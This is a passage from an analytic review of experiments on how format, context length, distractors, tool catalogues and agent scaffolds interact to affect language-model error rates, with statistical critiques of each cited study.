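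The questions also differ between lengths, so a harder set could be mistaken for an effect of length. To check for this, Eliav repeated 20 questions from the shortest version at every length, and he reports that the format reversals survive. But each longer version begins with the text of the shorter ones, so the facts needed to answer the repeated questions are always at the start. The check therefore provides little evidence about facts in the middle or at the end. Eliav is also inconsistent about Gemini Flash. He calls its change in ranking genuine in one passage, but in another he attributes the fall in its markdown error rate from 10% to 0% to the choice of questions.

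If the Sonnet 5 reversal is real, layout may not be the cause. Plain text needs about 20% fewer tokens than markdown for the same facts (374,000 against 471,000 in the longest version), so the shorter input could explain part of its advantage. Input length can't fully explain the results, because the table version is the longest, at 512,000 tokens, and its error rate was only 18.3%. Claude Haiku also did worst on the shortest version.

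Refusals matter more, because three quarters of Sonnet 5's markdown errors at 512,000 tokens were statements that it had insufficient information. That leaves about five wrong answers out of 60, or 8%. The format may therefore have changed how often the model declines to answer more than how well it finds facts. Refusals and wrong answers need separate error rates, as unreadable and wrong answers did in the format experiments.

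Refusals also rose steeply with context length when a question contained a false premise, such as an incorrect width for a star. Sonnet 5 refused to answer 15% of these questions at 2,000 tokens and 79% at 512,000, and Claude Haiku went from 0% to 90% by 128,000. At their longest context lengths, Sonnet 5 and Gemini Flash refused more often with markdown and prose, whereas Claude Haiku and Qwen 27B refused more often with the other two formats. None of the models invented an answer to any of the 5,760 questions about facts the text never states, although a model that refused every question would also get a perfect score on that test.

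### Many instructions at once

In Eliav's other experiment, the models wrote a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were structural, such as an exact closing sentence and a set number of paragraphs, and the rest required or banned particular words. The rules appeared in the same four formats, either in the system prompt (the standing instructions) or in the user's message. There were 20 essays for each combination of conditions.

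The share of essays that obeyed every rule fell from 59–94% with 10 rules, depending on the model, to 9–31% with 40. With 80 rules, three of Gemini Flash's 160 essays and one of Qwen 27B's were perfect, and the other three models produced none. No essay was perfect with 120 or 160 rules.

Some decline is inevitable because each extra rule is another chance to fail, but the share of perfect essays fell much faster than this would explain. Sonnet 5 obeyed all 10 rules in 94% of essays. If every rule failed independently at the rate this implies, about 77% of essays would be perfect with 40 rules and 60% with 80. The actual figures were 24% and 0%. The structural rules are harder and make up half of the first ten, so the calculation should, if anything, underestimate the share of perfect essays. Either the rules interfere with one another or the combined task is harder, since every required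 word has to fit into an essay of limited length.

With 80 or more rules, nearly every essay failed, so this measure could show little difference between the four formats. The share of individual rules obeyed leaves more room for differences, but markdown and plain text were still mostly within about 2 points of each other. Qwen 35B did consistently worse with markdown from 20 rules upwards, and the gap reached 4.8 points with 160 rules.

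With 40 rules, Gemini Flash's compliance was 18 percentage points lower when the rules were in prose than in plain text. With 80 rules, it was 11 points lower for prose and 15 points lower for tables. The other four models stayed within 2.5 points. When Eliav read the affected answers, many contained no essay, only the end of what looked like the model's internal check of the rules. Each format had 40 answers at each rule count, so about eight such failures, or somewhat more, would produce an 18-point drop. The effect of format therefore depended on both the model and the number of rules, and averaging over the five models would mostly hide this.

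Moving the rules within the prompt affected compliance about as much as changing their format, but the direction of the effect varied by model. With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message raised the share obeyed by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku and 5.1 for Qwen 35B, and lowered it by 8.7 for Gemini Flash and 1.8 for Qwen 27B. Sonnet 5 showed no clear effect. The intervals for these comparisons treat every rule check as independent, although the 12,800 checks for each placement come from only 80 essays. The 1.8-point effect may therefore be noise, though the larger effects are less likely to be.

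The four effects average 0.3 points, so placement would seem not to matter in pooled data. *Does the Voice Matter?* (2026), a study of software that detects frustration in clinical phone calls, reports a similar cancellation within one task. The amount of earlier conversation given to the model had opposite effects on short and long turns, so it had no visible effect across all the data.

Bodner (2026), in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, found another placement effect whose direction depends on the model. Decision models choose from a list of options, and a developer can add labelled examples to the request. For the main model, Jev, and three of six others, wrong labels did more damage when the examples were inside the option descriptions than when they were in a separate block. For two of the six others, wrong labels did less damage inside the descriptions.

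### The type, number and position of distractors

As the Book of Veyra gets longer, the number of rival records grows from 34 to 8,779, all in the same layout. Any effect of length in that experiment may therefore be partly an effect of similar distractors. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) kept the length constant. Every prompt had 300 records and about 20,000 tokens. Exactly one record answered the question, and only the type of the other 299 varied. The table gives the number of wrong answers out of completed calls.

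| Distractor records | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated objects | 0 of 51 | 0 of 60 |
| Same fictional world, different kind of fact | 0 of 36 | 0 of 60 |
| Same sentence template, different character | 4 of 36 | 2 of 60 |
| Same template and same surname | 0 of 32 | 1 of 60 |

The only statistically significant effect is Claude's 11-point drop (95% interval from 3 to 22), which comes from four errors. More than a third of Claude's calls failed for technical reasons, and the hardest prompts may be over-represented among the failed calls. A third model, Gemma 3 12B, completed only 72 of 1,840 calls. The difference between Claude and GPT-4.1 could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that models react differently to similar records.

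Ghaffari and colleagues find it paradoxical that records with the same surname caused fewer errors than records about other characters. They suggest that the first name remains a useful cue, while records with an identical structure have fewer features that distinguish them. But the same-surname records use the identical template too, so this doesn't explain the difference. The difference is only four errors against none, so it may be due to chance.

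A smaller experiment in the same paper varies both the number of distractors and their similarity to the true sentence. Gemma-3-4B had to find a secret code among 20, 50 or 100 other sentences. It always succeeded when the other sentences were ordinary filler or gave a differently labelled code, and almost always failed when they matched the true sentence except for the number. In a follow-up with 50 distractors, replacing one filler sentence with such a decoy cut accuracy from 100% to 67%, and a second decoy cut it to 33%.

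The paper treats this as evidence that a few confusable sentences cause most of the loss in accuracy. A simpler explanation is that the question had become unanswerable, because nothing distinguishes the true code from the decoys as the paper describes them. A model that picked a code at random would be right 50% of the time with one decoy, 33% with two and 9% with ten. Measured accuracy was 67%, 33% and 13%, and with only 15 trials per condition, these results fit guessing well.

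Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, provide much larger samples, but for only one small model, with 1.9 billion parameters. They gave it questions from two standard collections, Natural Questions and SQuAD, along with a passage containing the answer and one, two or four irrelevant passages. They put the answer either furthest from the question or right next to it.

| Questions | Position of the answer | Error, 1 distractor | Error, 4 distractors | Multiplier |
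|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Far from the question | 55.3% | 62.2% | 1.12 |
| Natural Questions | Next to the question | 54.3% | 56.8% | 1.05 |
| SQuAD | Far from the question | 52.2% | 63.3% | 1.21 |
| SQuAD | Next to the question | 49.9% | 54.3% | 1.09 |

Extra distractors did more harm when they stood between the answer and the question. On SQuAD, with about 7,500 questions, they added 11.1 points of error in the far position and 4.4 in the near one, a difference far too large to be due to chance. But R is only about 1.1, so multiplying separate factors for position and number of distractors would underestimate the error rate only slightly. Because the baseline error rate is about 50%, no multiplier can be much above 2. Each distractor also adds 200 words, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of their number from that of context length.

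Ghaffari and colleagues also tested context length and distractor removal together. GPT-4.1 answered the same 100 HotpotQA questions at seven lengths between 4,000 and 512,000 tokens, once with all the documents and once with only those a keyword search ranked highest. At 4,000 tokens, filtering raised the error rate slightly, from 34% to 36%. At 512,000 tokens, keeping the top 192 documents lowered it from 43% to 36% (the interval for the improvement is 0 to 14 points). R is about 0.8, so filtering seems to help more when there is more to filter out, but 100 questions are too few to be sure. Du and colleagues found a similar pattern for their copying remedy.

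The benefit also depended on how many documents the search kept. With only the top 16, it missed some of the necessary evidence for 21% of the questions at 512,000 tokens, and almost all of the benefit disappeared.

### The amount of reasoning a question needs

How much a long context hurts accuracy depends heavily on the task, so a length multiplier measured on one task may not apply to another. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested the open model Qwen3-8B on three tasks with inputs of about 2,000 to 28,000 tokens. The model found a single fact every time at every length. Its accuracy at identifying the most common words in the input fell to 90% at 28,000 tokens, while its accuracy at following a variable through six steps had already fallen to about 30% at 16,000. There were 30 trials per length, enough to establish a difference of this size.

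Longer problems often need more reasoning steps, so the effects of length and steps are easy to confuse. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) starts from logic problems in which context length and the number of proof steps (depth) have a correlation of 0.97. Estimating a separate multiplier for each from such data would count much of the same effect twice. The paper therefore adds a version that asks easier and harder questions about the same text, which removes the correlation. In that version, length and depth both lower accuracy, by comparable amounts on the log-odds scale. The paper's statistical model has no interaction term, so the paper assumes without testing that the two effects add on that scale.

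Two 2025 benchmarks cross distractors with reasoning difficulty. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, gave six models arithmetic problems with two to five steps and one to fifteen irrelevant statements. They report that the error rate grows as a power of the number of distractors, and that the exponent rises with the number of steps. For Grok-3-Beta, it rises from 0.11 with two steps to 0.49 with five. This would be a strong interaction, but the five-step exponent doesn't fit the accuracies they quote. With five steps, Grok's error rate rose from 57% with one distractor to 81% with fifteen, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.13, whereas an exponent of 0.49 would take it to over 200%.

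Their scoring is also strict, since it counts a whole solution as wrong if one step is faulty. Accuracy on the final answer fell less. Distractors may still do more harm in deeper problems, but the published exponents are not good evidence for this.

*CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi et al., 2025) tests 22 models in a full factorial design. Each puzzle is a series of statements that change people's clothes, location and other attributes, followed by a question about one person. The design varies the number of statements (20 to 250), the complexity of the puzzle and the share of statements about that person, giving 140 combinations. Most of the open models were tested on 100 puzzles per combination, which should be enough data to measure interactions. However, the paper estimates only main effects in its regression and leaves interactions to future work.

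The supplementary charts do suggest some. Models typically did worst when 25–50% of the statements were relevant. This dip in accuracy was shallow in simple puzzles and deep in complex ones, but it mostly vanished in puzzles with 250 statements. The likely reason is that most models solved only 20–30% of the longest puzzles whatever the distractors, which left little room for accuracy to fall further. The dip itself is hard to interpret because, for a fixed number of statements, adding distractors also reduces the number of relevant steps to follow.

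In *CogniLoad*, Kaiser and colleagues limited the prompt and answer to 32,000 tokens combined, which accounts for some of the effect of length. Gemini 2.5 Pro hit this limit in 268 of its 350 attempts at the longest puzzles, while GPT-5 hit it in only 32. Gemini's very steep decline with length therefore reflects how much it writes as well as how well it reasons, and might have been much gentler with a higher limit.

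In *Beyond Context Length*, Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026) report the only formal test of such interactions on realistic documents. They collected 6,550 questions about texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and measured how much evidence each question needs, how widely that evidence is scattered and how many dependent steps lead to the answer. For each of four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, scores dropped sharply with length when the evidence was scattered but stayed relatively stable when it was all in one place.

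Qin and colleagues did not assign these properties at random, so scattered questions may be harder for other reasons. Their measure of reasoning steps is also noisy. Two language models estimated the number of steps for each question and agreed exactly in only 66% of cases. This noise would make any interaction with the number of steps hard to detect.

Qin and colleagues also say that difficulty "compounds", because questions with moderately high values on all three properties are harder than those with one extreme value. They find this pattern broadly consistent with adding the three effects, with no interaction between them.

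### Proposed mechanisms

The most developed explanation concerns attention, the process by which a model gives more weight to some parts of its input than to others. In Ghaffari and colleagues' theory, the passage with the answer competes against the highest-scoring distractor. The more distractors there are, the higher the best of them is likely to score. This limits accuracy to at most

a₀ + (1 − a₀) × qᴺ

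where N is the number of distractors that really compete, q is the probability that any one of them stays below the critical score, and a₀ is the accuracy when the model overlooks the passage. The relevant number is N and not the length of the text, so neutral filler should do no harm.

The formula also predicts how the number and similarity of distractors interact. Suppose that a₀ is zero, that accuracy reaches the limit, and that more similar distractors lower q from 0.99 to 0.98. Going from 10 to 100 distractors then multiplies the error rate by 6.6 when q is 0.99 (from 10% to 63%) and by 4.7 when q is 0.98 (from 18% to 87%). R is about 0.7, so separate multipliers for number and similarity would overestimate the combined error rate. No experiment described above tests this prediction, because nearly every cell is at 0% or 100% in the one that crosses number with similarity. The theory's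 assumptions about attention scores also failed Ghaffari and colleagues' own statistical checks on two small open models.

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) supports the central idea. It reports that neutral text doesn't hurt performance in retrieval tasks, and that rival statements cause most of the decline as context gets longer. That seems to contradict Du and colleagues' results with masked filler, perhaps partly because the tasks differ. Their model could find the information but failed to solve the problems, much as Qwen3-8B could find a fact at a length where it could no longer follow six steps. Competition between passages can explain why a model fails to find information, but it doesn't obviously explain why a model fails to use what it finds.

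Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, provide more direct evidence for a different mechanism, because they intervened inside the models. They found that a model gives a higher probability to any word that has already appeared in its context, even a random one. When they switched off 3–10% of the model's attention heads, most of this effect disappeared and the model answered roughly as it would have without the distracting text. The experiments used GPT-2 XL and small Llama models with short prompts. The results explain why a distractor can do harm, but not why the harm would depend on length, position or reasoning depth.

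*Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that distractors resembling the question made step-by-step reasoning models reason for longer and answer less accurately, while longer distractors did not lengthen the reasoning. The paper suggests that models use the extra reasoning to check whether similar material is relevant. If so, similar distractors should be especially harmful under a tight output limit, like the one in *CogniLoad*.

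The format interactions are much less well explained. Refusals partly account for Sonnet 5's reversal, and Gemini Flash's failures involved leaked reasoning, but nobody has explained why some formats trigger these failures and others don't. Nor has anyone proposed a mechanism for Claude Haiku's collapse on plain text, Qwen 35B's better performance on plain text, or the opposite effects of placement. Without a mechanism, an analyst has no basis for predicting which format will fail on a new model, or at what length, and has to measure it.

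## Experiments on tools and agent scaffolds

In the experiments described so far, the researchers chose everything the model read, but an agent chooses part of what it reads because every tool it calls returns more text. The tool catalogue (the list of tools a model may call) and the scaffold therefore affect the length and content of the context, as well as what the model can do.

### The size of the tool catalogue

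*EarthVerse* (Cui, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 405 investigations of natural disasters. The agent gets a folder of reports, measurements and satellite data about one event, typically about 34 files, and must work out which ones answer the question. The answer and the research behind it each count for half of the 100-point score.

One experiment tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with tool catalogues of increasing size. The six basic tools let the model list, read and search files, inspect tables, run Python code and submit the answer. The larger catalogues add specialist tools for subjects such as weather, maps and earthquakes.

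| Number of tools | 6 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 70 | 100 | 170 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 65.0 | 58.7 | 60.0 | 59.8 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 55.2 |

The agent scored 9.8 points lower with the full catalogue than with the six basic tools. If missing points count as errors, its error rate was about 1.3 times as high. But the score did not fall steadily as tools were added, since the agent did almost as well with 100 tools as with six, and better than with ten. Cui and colleagues conclude that the number of tools does not fully explain the decline. They suggest that extra tools allow alternative analyses with different assumptions, and that the agent then mixes up their results.

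Chance may explain the result equally well. The researchers give no confidence intervals for this experiment, and their per-task averages are all multiples of 0.05, which suggests only 20 tasks. With 20 tasks, one complete failure can move the average by 5 points. That may have happened here, because the score on tasks that combine many sources fell from 97.5 with six tools to 47.5 with 170, as it would if the agent completely failed one of two such tasks. Another experiment on the same tasks suggests how much scores vary by chance. With a limit of 96 turns, the agent made about 14 tool calls per task, so the limit can rarely have mattered, yet the score rose by 3.7 points when the researchers removed it.

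The choice of tools may matter as much as their number. The score was 66.4 when software selected the 20 tools that best matched each task, compared with 60.0 for a fixed set of 20. From that starting point, telling the agent which kinds of tools would be useful added only 2.2 points (95% interval −3.6 to 7.3), while telling it which files contained the evidence added 14.7 points (5.5 to 24.7). GPT-5.5 apparently had more trouble finding the right evidence than choosing the right tool.

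K, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025), in *InData*, tested more models on far more questions. The models had to answer questions about spreadsheets with 100 simple tools, such as one that computes the mean of a column, and could not write code. The researchers took the questions that at least one of two strong models had solved, noted which tools the solution used, and asked the questions again with only those tools available. These are the error rates for six of the eight models:

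| Model | Easy, needed tools only | Easy, all 100 tools | Hard, needed tools only | Hard, all 100 tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 8.0% | 1.7% | 20.8% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 9.9% | 5.5% | 29.6% | 22.3% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 7.5% | 2.7% | 35.9% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 12.4% | 6.3% | 40.8% | 41.3% |
| xLAM-3B | 44.0% | 53.9% | 95.4% | 98.1% |
| xLAM-1B | 57.2% | 88.9% | 99.5% | 100.0% |

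On easy questions, the full catalogue multiplied the error rate by 0.2 for gpt-oss-120B and by 1.6 for xLAM-1B. Catalogue size therefore affected the two models in opposite directions, and with almost 480 easy questions, the difference is far too large to be due to chance. The two small models fail nearly all the hard questions with either set of tools, so those results give little evidence of how catalogue size affects them.

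The benefit for the large models is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the two strong models that supplied the solutions, gpt-oss-120B and Qwen3-Next-80B, had between them already solved every question with the full catalogue. But gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-30B were not used to select the questions, and they also did better on easy questions with all 100 tools. K and colleagues think that large models benefit from the flexibility. A model with only the needed tools has to follow another model's solution and may be unable to recover from a mistake.

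Results for longer catalogues can also be misleading when the right tool is sometimes missing. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues at Meta, 2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 pick one function from shortlists drawn from a pool of 370. The functions came from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of whether models call the right function. When the right function was on the list, Claude picked it 87.1% of the time from lists of five and 93.1% from lists whose length varied with the query and averaged about two.

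Repantis and colleagues take this as a sign that shorter lists help the model choose. But the shorter lists included the right function for only 77% of the queries, compared with 84% for lists of five, and the queries they missed were harder than average. Shorter lists brought no gain for the system as a whole. Across all 120 queries, Claude chose the right function 71.7% of the time with the shorter lists and 73.3% with lists of five. On queries of medium difficulty, the figures were about 48% and 61%.

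Repantis and colleagues also cite two earlier studies, *LongFuncEval* and *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling* (both 2025), for the finding that function calling becomes less accurate as tool catalogues grow or similar tools are added. *LongFuncEval* also varies the length of the tools' responses, which is another way tools can fill the context.

### Misleading tools

A larger catalogue can cause a wrong tool call only if the model calls tools. In *TOOLMATH*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) turned the steps of worked solutions to mathematics problems into Python tools. They gave models the right tools, the right tools plus five distractors from the same area of mathematics, or only the distractors. The table shows each model's accuracy, with the share of problems on which it called a tool in parentheses.

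| Model | Right tools | Right tools and distractors | Distractors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.2% (3.9%) | 99.2% (5.1%) | 99.0% (0.3%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.2% (5.4%) | 99.0% (18.9%) | 98.9% (17.6%) |
| Claude 4.6 | 98.4% (65.6%) | 97.8% (67.8%) | 97.8% (15.2%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.9% (86.4%) | 55.3% (86.2%) | 49.8% (67.2%) |

GPT-5 solved almost every problem without tools, so the tool catalogue could hardly affect its results. Claude used tools on two thirds of the problems when the right ones were available, but on only 15% when it had only distractors. By contrast, Meta's small Llama 3 8B called a tool on 93% of the problems when it had only distractors, and got 8% of the answers right.

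The three strongest models didn't need the tools, so the experiment shows only that they can ignore bad tools on problems they can already solve. An agent that has to look up a fact or change a file can't ignore its tools. Small differences for the older models also call for some caution. With only distractors, GPT-4o-mini's overall accuracy is given as 49.8%, which is impossible if its accuracy was 40.8% on problems where it called a tool and 39.7% on those where it didn't.

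Choi and colleagues also conclude that distractors resembling the right tools do more harm on problems with more steps, but their detailed results for GPT-4o-mini don't support this interaction between similarity and difficulty. On seven-step problems, average accuracy was 37% with the most similar distractors and 28% with the least similar. On problems with eight or more steps, accuracy was lower with the most similar distractors than with the least similar, but it was lowest (14%) with tools picked at random from the same area of mathematics. Judging by the fractions in the results, there were only about 15 seven-step problems and 7 longer ones, so the differences may well be noise. Increasing the number of distractors from 5 to 50 also had no consistent effect.

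### Prompt format in tool calling

The Berkeley leaderboard tests format sensitivity by varying the prompt format while keeping the requested function calls the same. In a related test, K and colleagues slightly changed the column names in their hard questions, for example from "patient_age" to "patient age", so that they no longer matched the spreadsheet exactly. An agent can recover by looking up the real names, which takes one or two extra tool calls.

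The change raised gpt-oss-120B's error rate from 30.4% to 39.0% (1.3 times) and Qwen3-Next-80B's from 32.5% to 36.4% (1.1 times). A tool that needs an exact name returns an error even when the wording differs so slightly that a person would barely notice. The researchers did not repeat the test with models that write their own code, so the results don't show whether wording matters more when a model works through tools.

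The wording of the tool catalogue may also matter. When Cui and colleagues replaced the tools' names with meaningless ones, GPT-5.5's score fell by 8.3 points, but the interval runs from a loss of 23.6 points to a gain of 6.3.

### Three scaffolds and five models on GAIA

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested directly whether scaffolds have the same effect on different models. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace used 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 from the harder Level 2. Five models attempted each question three times with each of three scaffolds, for a total of 6,255 planned attempts. Starace registered the hypotheses and design before collecting data, but the runs departed from the plan in some ways, for example by leaving the models' extended reasoning off.

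The scaffolds organise the work differently:

- In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and calling tools until it answers.
- In planner-actor-rater, a planner breaks the task into steps, an actor carries them out with tools, and a rater checks the answer and can send it back.
- In planner-then-executor, the model writes a plan without access to tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

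The table shows the error rates after Starace excluded attempts affected by a software fault at one provider.

| Model | Level 1, ReAct | Level 1, planner-actor-rater | Level 1, planner-then-executor | Level 2, ReAct | Level 2, planner-actor-rater | Level 2, planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.1% | 51.7% | 76.6% | 68.6% | 49.3% | 75.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.0% | 21.1% | 20.5% | 47.7% | 25.6% | 29.0% |
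| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.0% | 19.3% | 16.4% | 44.2% | 16.3% | 17.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.4% | 17.0% | 15.7% | 30.6% | 24.8% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 18.9% | 15.7% | 15.1% | 23.6% | 22.1% | 17.8% |

The largest gap between scaffolds is 28 points, for Opus at Level 2. Using ReAct instead of planner-actor-rater multiplied Opus's error rate by 2.7 at Level 2 but reduced it by about 10% at Level 1.

Starace predicted that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models. Among the Claude models this was true at Level 1, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. At Level 2 the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus went from the least sensitive of the five models to the most sensitive. Choi and colleagues report something similar in mathematics, where the choice of scaffold made little difference on short problems and more on long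 ones.

GPT-5.5 had the smallest gap at Level 2, at 6 points, and a 4-point gap at Level 1. Much of both gaps may be due to chance, since no difference between two scaffolds was statistically significant for GPT-5.5.

To test for an interaction, Starace fitted two logistic regressions. In the first, each scaffold shifts the log-odds of success by the same amount for every model, and in the second, the shift can differ between models. If the first were correct, the improvement in fit from the second would follow a chi-square distribution with 8 degrees of freedom and would exceed 15.5 only 5% of the time. In the main analysis it was 82.95, so the effect of a scaffold on the log-odds of success differs between models.

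The test somewhat overstates the evidence because it adjusts for each question's difficulty but otherwise treats the three attempts as independent. Even if the second and third attempts added no information, though, the statistic would be about 28, and a value that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. Neither regression lets a scaffold's effect vary with the difficulty level, so neither formally tests Opus's change between Levels 1 and 2.

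### Provider errors and unequal tools

The 28-point gap depends on how attempts affected by a software fault are counted. Anthropic's service returned an error code that its own programming library could not read, which affected 314 attempts, all with Claude models in the two scaffolds that use a planner. The main analysis counts these attempts as failures. Opus's gap is then 14 points instead of 28 at Level 2 and 13 instead of 3 at Level 1, and the largest gap in the experiment is Haiku's 23 points at Level 1. Excluding the affected attempts strengthens the evidence for an interaction (chi-square of 122.18).

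The main analysis includes the failures, so it describes the reliability that someone running these agents at the time would have seen. Excluding the fault makes more sense for measuring the effect of the scaffold itself, but it removes 17% of Opus's planner-actor-rater attempts at Level 2, and those may not be typical. After the exclusion, Opus does slightly better with that scaffold at Level 2 than at Level 1, which suggests that some of the removed attempts were on harder questions. The gap is 14 points if all the removed attempts would have failed, and 31 if all would have succeeded.

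The other problem is that ReAct had different tools. It used the evaluation software's default set, which includes a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had web search and a text editor. Any comparison with ReAct therefore reflects both the scaffold and the tools. ReAct made about 22 tool calls per attempt at Level 2, compared with 9 and 6 for the others, but this may partly be because browsing takes more steps than searching. The different tools may also explain why the software fault, which occurred when a model fetched a web page, did not affect ReAct.

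Planner-actor-rater and planner-then-executor had the same tools, so tools can't explain the differences between their error rates. At Level 2, Haiku's error rate was 26 points higher with planner-then-executor than with planner-actor-rater (95% interval 17 to 36), or 1.5 times as high. Gemini's was 11 points lower (4 to 19), or 0.6 times as high. For Sonnet, Opus and GPT-5.5, the difference was less than 5 points.

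This crossover passes VanderWeele and Knol's check, and it remains when the affected attempts count as failures. The evidence for Haiku's loss is very strong, but Gemini's gain is less certain. It is about 2.8 times its standard error and only just survives a correction for the ten such comparisons. Even if Gemini's gain were due to chance, Haiku's large loss and the near-zero effects for three other models would still be an interaction.

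Haiku's loss may have more to do with formatting than with planning. GAIA's scorer compares the answer with a reference answer. Planner-actor-rater has a special tool for submitting the answer and a rater that checks its format, whereas planner-then-executor only includes an instruction to return the bare value. If Haiku often added an explanation, the scorer would have marked correct answers as wrong. Starace puts planning and formatting failures in the same category, so the published figures don't show which mattered more.

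### Coding agents

Results from programming suggest a much smaller effect on accuracy. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, with three open-source scaffolds (Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK) on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, the share of tasks solved differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between scaffolds, and only the largest difference was statistically significant.

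The scaffolds differed far more in token use, with some using up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as others. Each scaffold also tended to fail in its own way, and this was the same with both models. OpenCode's failures, for example, often involved idle loops and timeouts.

These results contradict Starace less than the headline figures suggest. With 50 tasks, a difference of 8 points is four tasks, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. And the 28-point gap on GAIA comes from a comparison in which the tools differed. When the GAIA tools were the same, three of the five models showed Level 2 differences as small as those in the coding experiment. The two models Vats and Golev tested could be more like those three than like Haiku.

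A scaffold can still have a large effect on coding if it addresses a problem the model faces. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) compared two versions of one scaffold. The control gave the model the full conversation in order. The treatment shortened old tool results as the context filled up and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled.

The main test used 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software problems. Each attempt had a context window of only 20,480 tokens and a limit of 480 seconds. The treatment raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72, so the error rate fell from 75% to 57%. Three other models also improved, although the scaffold had not been adjusted for them. With a wide context window, the two versions solved similar numbers of tasks.

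The benefit of this scaffold therefore depended on the size of the context window. Testing only the wide window would have shown almost no effect, while testing only the tight one would have greatly overestimated the effect for an agent with plenty of room. Trimming is the likely reason, since it matters most when space is short, but the treatment also included the response to stalled work, and the comparison doesn't separate the two. The 20,480-token window is very small by current standards.

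Trimming the context too much can lower an agent's score. Cui and colleagues varied how much of the conversation GPT-5.5 kept before the scaffold summarised the rest. The score was 50.2 with aggressive summarising, 63.9 with a long but limited history and 58.6 with the full history. Under aggressive summarising, the agent listed the available files more than four times as often as with the long history, apparently because it kept losing track of what it had found. The difference between the long and full histories is close to the noise level for these 20 tasks, but the drop from aggressive summarising is much larger.

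### Stopping rules and reasoning effort

A scaffold also limits how long an agent can run, and the same limit can affect models differently. K and colleagues allowed 40 turns for hard questions. The open model gpt-oss-120B reached that limit in 15% of its attempts and Qwen3-Next-80B in only 1.6%, because Qwen more often gave up or answered sooner. Their error rates on the hard questions were 30.4% and 32.5%, respectively. A higher limit could have put gpt-oss-120B well ahead, so the comparison depends partly on the turn limit.

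Cui and colleagues also found that the effect of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts or answers, reversed depending on the scaffold. When GPT-5.5 received a fixed summary of the evidence and could not look anything up, raising the effort from none to medium lowered its score from 43 to 24. When the model could search the files itself, the same change raised its score from 51 to 63. If missing points are counted as errors, the extra reasoning multiplied the error rate by 1.3 in the first case and by 0.8 in the second.

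They suggest that extra reasoning helps when the model can use it to fetch new evidence or redo a calculation, and otherwise tends to reinforce an early mistake, but the experiment does not test this explanation. The size of the effect is also uncertain because, judging from the published averages, some settings seem to cover fewer tasks than others, and the highest effort level only a handful. But the two effects at medium effort are large and point in opposite directions, so an analyst should not apply a reasoning-effort multiplier from plain question answering to agents.

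### Why tools are hard to separate from context

A tool catalogue adds to the text a model has to read. Repantis and colleagues put a typical tool description at about 200 tokens, so 100 tools take up 20,000 tokens before the task begins, which would fill almost all of Lewis's tight window. In *EarthVerse*, by contrast, going from 6 to 170 tools added only about 5,000 tokens per turn, or roughly 30 per tool, judging by total token counts. The same number of tools can therefore mean very different context lengths, so a multiplier for "100 tools" from one system may not apply to another.

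Tool outputs also add to the context. The tools in *InData* return a number or a file name, so even 16 calls add little text. Web pages are much longer. In Starace's experiment, the accumulated text sometimes exceeded the 200,000-token windows of Haiku and Sonnet. This caused 33 attempts to fail at least once, 27 of them Haiku attempts with planner-actor-rater, and the reruns had to drop the oldest tool results. The effect of a scaffold on Haiku is therefore partly an effect of context length.

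Tool outputs can also contain distractors, but an agent has some control over what it reads. When Cui and colleagues added irrelevant files to the folders, GPT-5.5's score rose by only 0.4 points (interval −6.8 to 7.3), although the agent did more work. A file the agent never opens can't mislead it much, whereas in most of the earlier distractor experiments the irrelevant text was already in the prompt.

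This makes it difficult to run a factorial experiment that varies the number of tools and context length. Calculating the interaction ratio R requires a cell with many tools and a short context, which may be impossible to create because a long tool catalogue makes the context long. Shortening the tool descriptions would create this cell, but it would also change how well the model can use the tools.

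A partial solution is to pad the small catalogue with neutral text until it is as long as the large one. Comparing the padded and unpadded versions would measure the effect of length, and comparing the padded version with the large catalogue would measure the effect of having more tools to choose from. K and colleagues point out that their full catalogue is longer as well as offering more choice, but they did not include this control.

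Whether to separate the effect of tools from the effect of context length depends on the decision. A developer who wants to know what happens if they add 50 tools should measure the combined effect, because the added tools will always lengthen the context in that system. An analyst who plans to multiply a tool factor by a separate factor for context length needs the effect of the tools at a fixed length, since otherwise the product counts the length of the tool descriptions twice.

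## A factorial experiment on safety benchmarks

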